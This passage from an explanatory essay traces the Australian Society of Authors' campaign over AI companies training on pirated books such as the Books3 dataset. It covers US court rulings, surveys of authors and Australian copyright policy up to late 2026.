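In July the ASA could not show which Australian books, if any, AI companies had used. In late September *The Atlantic*, an American magazine, published a tool that let authors search for their books in Books3, a dataset that developers had used to train AI models. In the days that followed, more than 150 authors who had not known their work was in the dataset found it there and contacted the ASA.

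Books3 contained 183,000 books downloaded from pirate sources, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *ASA response to use of Australian books to train AI* (2023). Dudley-Nicholson (2023), in *Why stolen Australian books are being used to train AI*, put the total at more than 191,000 titles, including as many as 18,000 by Australian authors. One of the titles was Trent Dalton's *Boy Swallows Universe*, which draws on his mother's life. Dalton called the book's use "very creepy".

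Not every AI company had necessarily used the books in Books3. Meta had trained its LLaMA models on the dataset, and Bloomberg said it would not use Books3 for future commercial versions of its AI tool. The ASA said it was unclear whether OpenAI had used Books3. OpenAI had described two other collections, Books1 and Books2, without listing their contents. The ASA suspected that these also came largely from pirate sites but could not prove it, which was one reason it wanted companies to disclose their training data.

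### Lanchester's argument from fairness

Lanchester made her fullest public argument about AI in the ASA's statement on Books3, where she called the issue "one of basic fairness". She compared AI companies to a supermarket that charges for fruit and vegetables but pays nothing to the farmers who grew them. She argued that developers took authors' property without permission, that the books were essential to a product the developers charge for, and that a fair market pays the people who supply what a product is made from. She concluded that developers should license the books they use. She also said the ASA was "not anti-tech" and that licensing could open new opportunities for creative industries.

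Developers copied books without asking, and they argue that they did not need permission. In the United States they rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent, and courts there have partly agreed. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books. He added that training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

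Anthropic then proposed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book, to settle the case over its pirated copies, according to the Australian Society of Authors' (2025) submission to the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body. The proposed settlement supports Lanchester's complaint about Books3, which was also pirated. But under Alsup's reasoning, a company could buy one copy of each book and train on it without a licence. Lanchester could still call this lawful use unfair, but authors would then need a change in the law, not just better enforcement.

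OpenAI's claim that it could not build powerful AI tools without copyright material supports her premise that the books were essential. Leah Henrickson, a lecturer in digital media, told Dudley-Nicholson that books were so useful because they contain long trains of thought, while the AI systems of 2023 were best at short passages.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, author and ally of the ASA, disagreed. He told a Senate hearing in 2025 that using copyright works was "not technically necessary", according to the Australian Society of Authors' *‘It’s not copy-charity. It’s copyright’* (2025). He has also said that developers could use plenty of text that is out of copyright or whose owners have consented. If he is right, the companies had no excuse for not asking permission, but it is harder to argue that their products depended on authors' books. No single book among 183,000 was essential either,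 so it is hard to say what each author is owed. Rob Nicholls, a regulation scholar, thought in 2023 that the large developers would probably be content to pay a very small amount.

The comparison with farmers is weakest on what authors lose. A farmer can sell an apple only once, but an author can still sell a book after a company has copied it. The author loses the licence fee and any sales or commissions that go to AI-generated work instead. Alsup gave such lost sales no weight and likened the competition to that from schoolchildren taught to write well. Chhabria rejected that comparison and thought lost sales could decide a case. The ASA has given examples of the competition, including an Amazon author called "A.I. Maverick" who published at least 20 titles in two months, some imitating bestsellers. It has not shown how many sales human authors lost to such books.

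Lanchester expected companies to argue that AI's value to the public justified any means. She replied that this would enrich a few powerful companies at the expense of thousands of creators. Her reply leaves out the benefit to users. A better answer is that developers can pay authors and still build their products. HarperCollins, for example, has offered authors, who can choose whether to take part, US$2,500 a title for a three-year licence that lets Microsoft train AI on their books.

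In Australia the same objection is usually about investment. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly said in September 2026 that the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia while copyright barriers remained. *No free pass for AI*, a briefing by the law firm Hamilton Locke, reports that Anthropic has said it cannot efficiently find and license works from many smaller copyright owners. Collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many owners, could reduce that problem. The head of APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in this way, told AI companies: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price". Copyright law has not kept data centres out of Australia. Anthropic signed its first deal for one in September 2026, but unless the law changes it is expected to run its models there and not train them. A copyright exception might therefore bring some training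 to Australia, at authors' expense.

### Training outside Australia

The ASA's October 2023 submission lists Lanchester first among its contacts. In it, the ASA wrote that copying books for training would be unlawful in Australia, but conceded that Australian law probably did not apply to the companies that had done it overseas. It said the Copyright Act "doesn't offer" Australian authors "any protection" against those companies. Yet the ASA also stated in a heading that the models "have been built unlawfully", which is more than its own legal analysis supports.

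The concession limits two of the ASA's main demands: keeping the Copyright Act as it was and requiring opt-in licences under it. These would control training inside Australia but would not reach the companies that had used Books3. The ASA therefore proposed a code like the News Media Bargaining Code, under which the government can designate a digital platform and force it to bargain with news publishers. The threat of designation had been enough to make Google and Facebook sign deals, and the ASA hoped a similar threat would make AI companies negotiate collective licences with writers and illustrators.

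An article that The Conversation published soon after the Books3 search tool appeared questioned whether copyright was the right remedy. It argued that an individual author would win too little to make suing worthwhile, and that AI output would rarely be similar enough to one book to infringe its copyright. The article suggested a levy on paid AI tools, much as the ASA had in July. The Anthropic settlement later showed that a class action could win a worthwhile sum per book, but that case was in an American court and concerned piracy. In 2025 the ASA still thought suing the technology companies was too risky, according to AAP's *Aussie authors launch bid to close the book on AI theft*.

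### What authors said in surveys

The Australian Society of Authors (ASA) received 208 responses to its April 2023 survey. According to its *Survey results* (2023), a small minority of respondents used AI tools in their work, but there was "overwhelming concern" about the threat to their professions. About 20 per cent used the tools at least partly, according to a blog post about the results, disassociated's *Australian authors, illustrators say generative AI is a threat* (2023).

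Macquarie University ran a more detailed survey in November and December 2024, just after Lanchester left. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) analyses online responses from 419 ASA members.

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Training on creators' work without compensation is unfair | 91% |
| Would not allow training on existing works, even for payment | 79% |
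| Would not allow training on future works, even for payment | 77% |
| AI could replace or reduce their current income from writing or illustrating | 70% |
| Had not used generative AI in their professional work | 82% |
| Were certain that AI companies had trained on their work | 13% |
| Were certain they had lost job opportunities to AI | 7% |

The refusals complicate Lanchester's comparison with farmers. Farmers want to sell their produce and complain only if nobody pays them, but most of these authors did not want to sell at any price. A levy or a compulsory licence would pay them for a use they did not want, and only opt-in licensing would let them refuse.

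Half of those who would allow training for payment would accept no less than $1,000 for an existing work, including 14 per cent who wanted at least $10,000. Judging by the percentages, this group had only about 67 people, too few to estimate a market price.

The survey also probably overstates opposition among authors generally. The ASA distributed it, members chose whether to answer, and the 419 respondents were only about a tenth of the membership. Those who felt strongly about AI had more reason to respond, though the university also offered three $200 prizes. Even in such a group, few reported losing work, although another 18 per cent thought they might have lost some.

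The ASA was running another survey in September 2025. Of the roughly 400 people who had responded by then, 98 per cent said companies should ask permission and 92 per cent wanted compensation for past training. Those who wanted compensation could still refuse to license their work for future training.

### From the Senate report to the proposed exception

The Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024, while Lanchester still led the Australian Society of Authors (ASA). At one of its hearings, Amazon and Google argued that their models needed enormous amounts of copyright material to be effective and less biased. The ASA reported that Amazon's representative could not say whether the company had trained AI on Australian work from Kindle, Audible or Prime Video.

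The committee reported in November 2024, when Lanchester's successor, Lucy Hayward, led the Australian Society of Authors (ASA). It recommended that the government require developers to disclose the copyright works they used, and to license and pay for them, according to the ASA's *ASA welcomes Senate report AI recommendations* (2024). It also called for urgent consultation on paying creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. The recommendations were close to the ASA's 2023 demands but did not bind the government.

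In March 2025 *The Atlantic* published a search tool for a much larger pirate collection, Library Genesis, which Meta had used for training. Almost 1,900 members of the Australian Society of Authors (ASA) reported finding about 12,000 of their books in it. Authors were also learning that opt-in deals could be poor. The publisher Black Inc asked its authors to agree within days to a broad sub-licence for AI training in return for half of the net receipts, according to the ASA's *Artificial intelligence*. Authors can refuse such an offer but may find it hard to judge or negotiate, as with other publishing contracts.

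In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked in an interim report whether Australia should adopt a text and data mining exception. The commission said an exception would not be a "blank cheque" for AI companies, but Hayward told IT Brief Australia the ASA was unconvinced. In its formal reply, the ASA argued that an exception would destroy the new market for AI licences. It also complained that the commission had ignored piracy and the productivity of the copyright industries, which the ASA valued at $124 billion. That figure comes from a study of the years 2006 to 2018 and covers far more than books, so it does not measure what authors stood to lose.

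The Attorney-General's Department announced in October 2025 that the government had ruled out the exception. The ASA had sought this result since 2023, though every other creative industry had also campaigned for it. The government then asked its advisory group on copyright and AI to consider a paid collective licensing system. According to *Copyright and AI*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, this was the first real focus on such a system for AI.

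### The position at the end of 2026

On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that Australian creators would keep control of their work and its price, and said that "Anything less, is theft". The Australian Society of Authors warmly welcomed the speech. The government planned to introduce legislation in early 2027 and was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing. Under a statutory licence, the law gives permission and the owner is entitled only to payment.

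By then the Australian Society of Authors had changed its demands, mainly to deal with training abroad. The later demands in this table come from its AI page and its *Government commits to copyright protections* (2026).

| Issue | ASA position in 2023 | ASA position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Required by law | A condition of doing business in Australia |
| Books already used | A levy or a universal basic income | Continuing payment while the works remain in the models |
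| Future training | Opt-in licensing | Permission through direct or voluntary collective licences |
| Training abroad | A bargaining code and international coordination | A ban on importing AI models that infringe Australian copyright law |

The ASA also wants the Copyright Act to reject the companies' claim that models keep no copies of the works used to train them. It has asked for statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of the exact loss. It says it aims to give authors bargaining power, because almost none could afford to sue. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* treats it as an open question whether protecting creators from training abroad requires changing the law.

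Two months after Albanese's speech, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government proposals that appeared to contradict it. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), one option would let an AI company train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made enough deals with rights companies. Under the other, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also license non-members' work. Under both options, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

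Both options are opt-out systems, the opposite of what the ASA had asked for in 2023. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Her description is fair about consent, but the government's options include payment, which the exception it had ruled out did not. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

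Authors and publishers' groups campaigned against the proposals through October and November. Sue (2026) reported in *Australian authors fight the watering down of copyright law for AI* that the novelists Charlotte Wood and Markus Zusak and the writer Anna Funder spoke at a parliamentary inquiry. In a letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations objected that opt-outs depended on burdensome registries or unworkable technical measures. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another industry group, noted that the government had still not released a draft law. The Point, published by a think tank that opposes the proposals, reported in *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) that they remained under consideration on 21 November.

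Lanchester does not appear to have commented publicly on these proposals or on the exception the government rejected in 2025. Her one known statement on AI since leaving the ASA is in *Joy in the creative process during the AI revolution with Olivia Lanchester*, an undated Writing NSW article that describes her as a consultant. She urged writers to "passionately defend" their copyright, get advice on contracts and support the ASA's campaign against the "extractive practices" of multinational technology companies. She also argued that writing remains a vital skill as technology changes, and that writers together can sway public opinion and governments.
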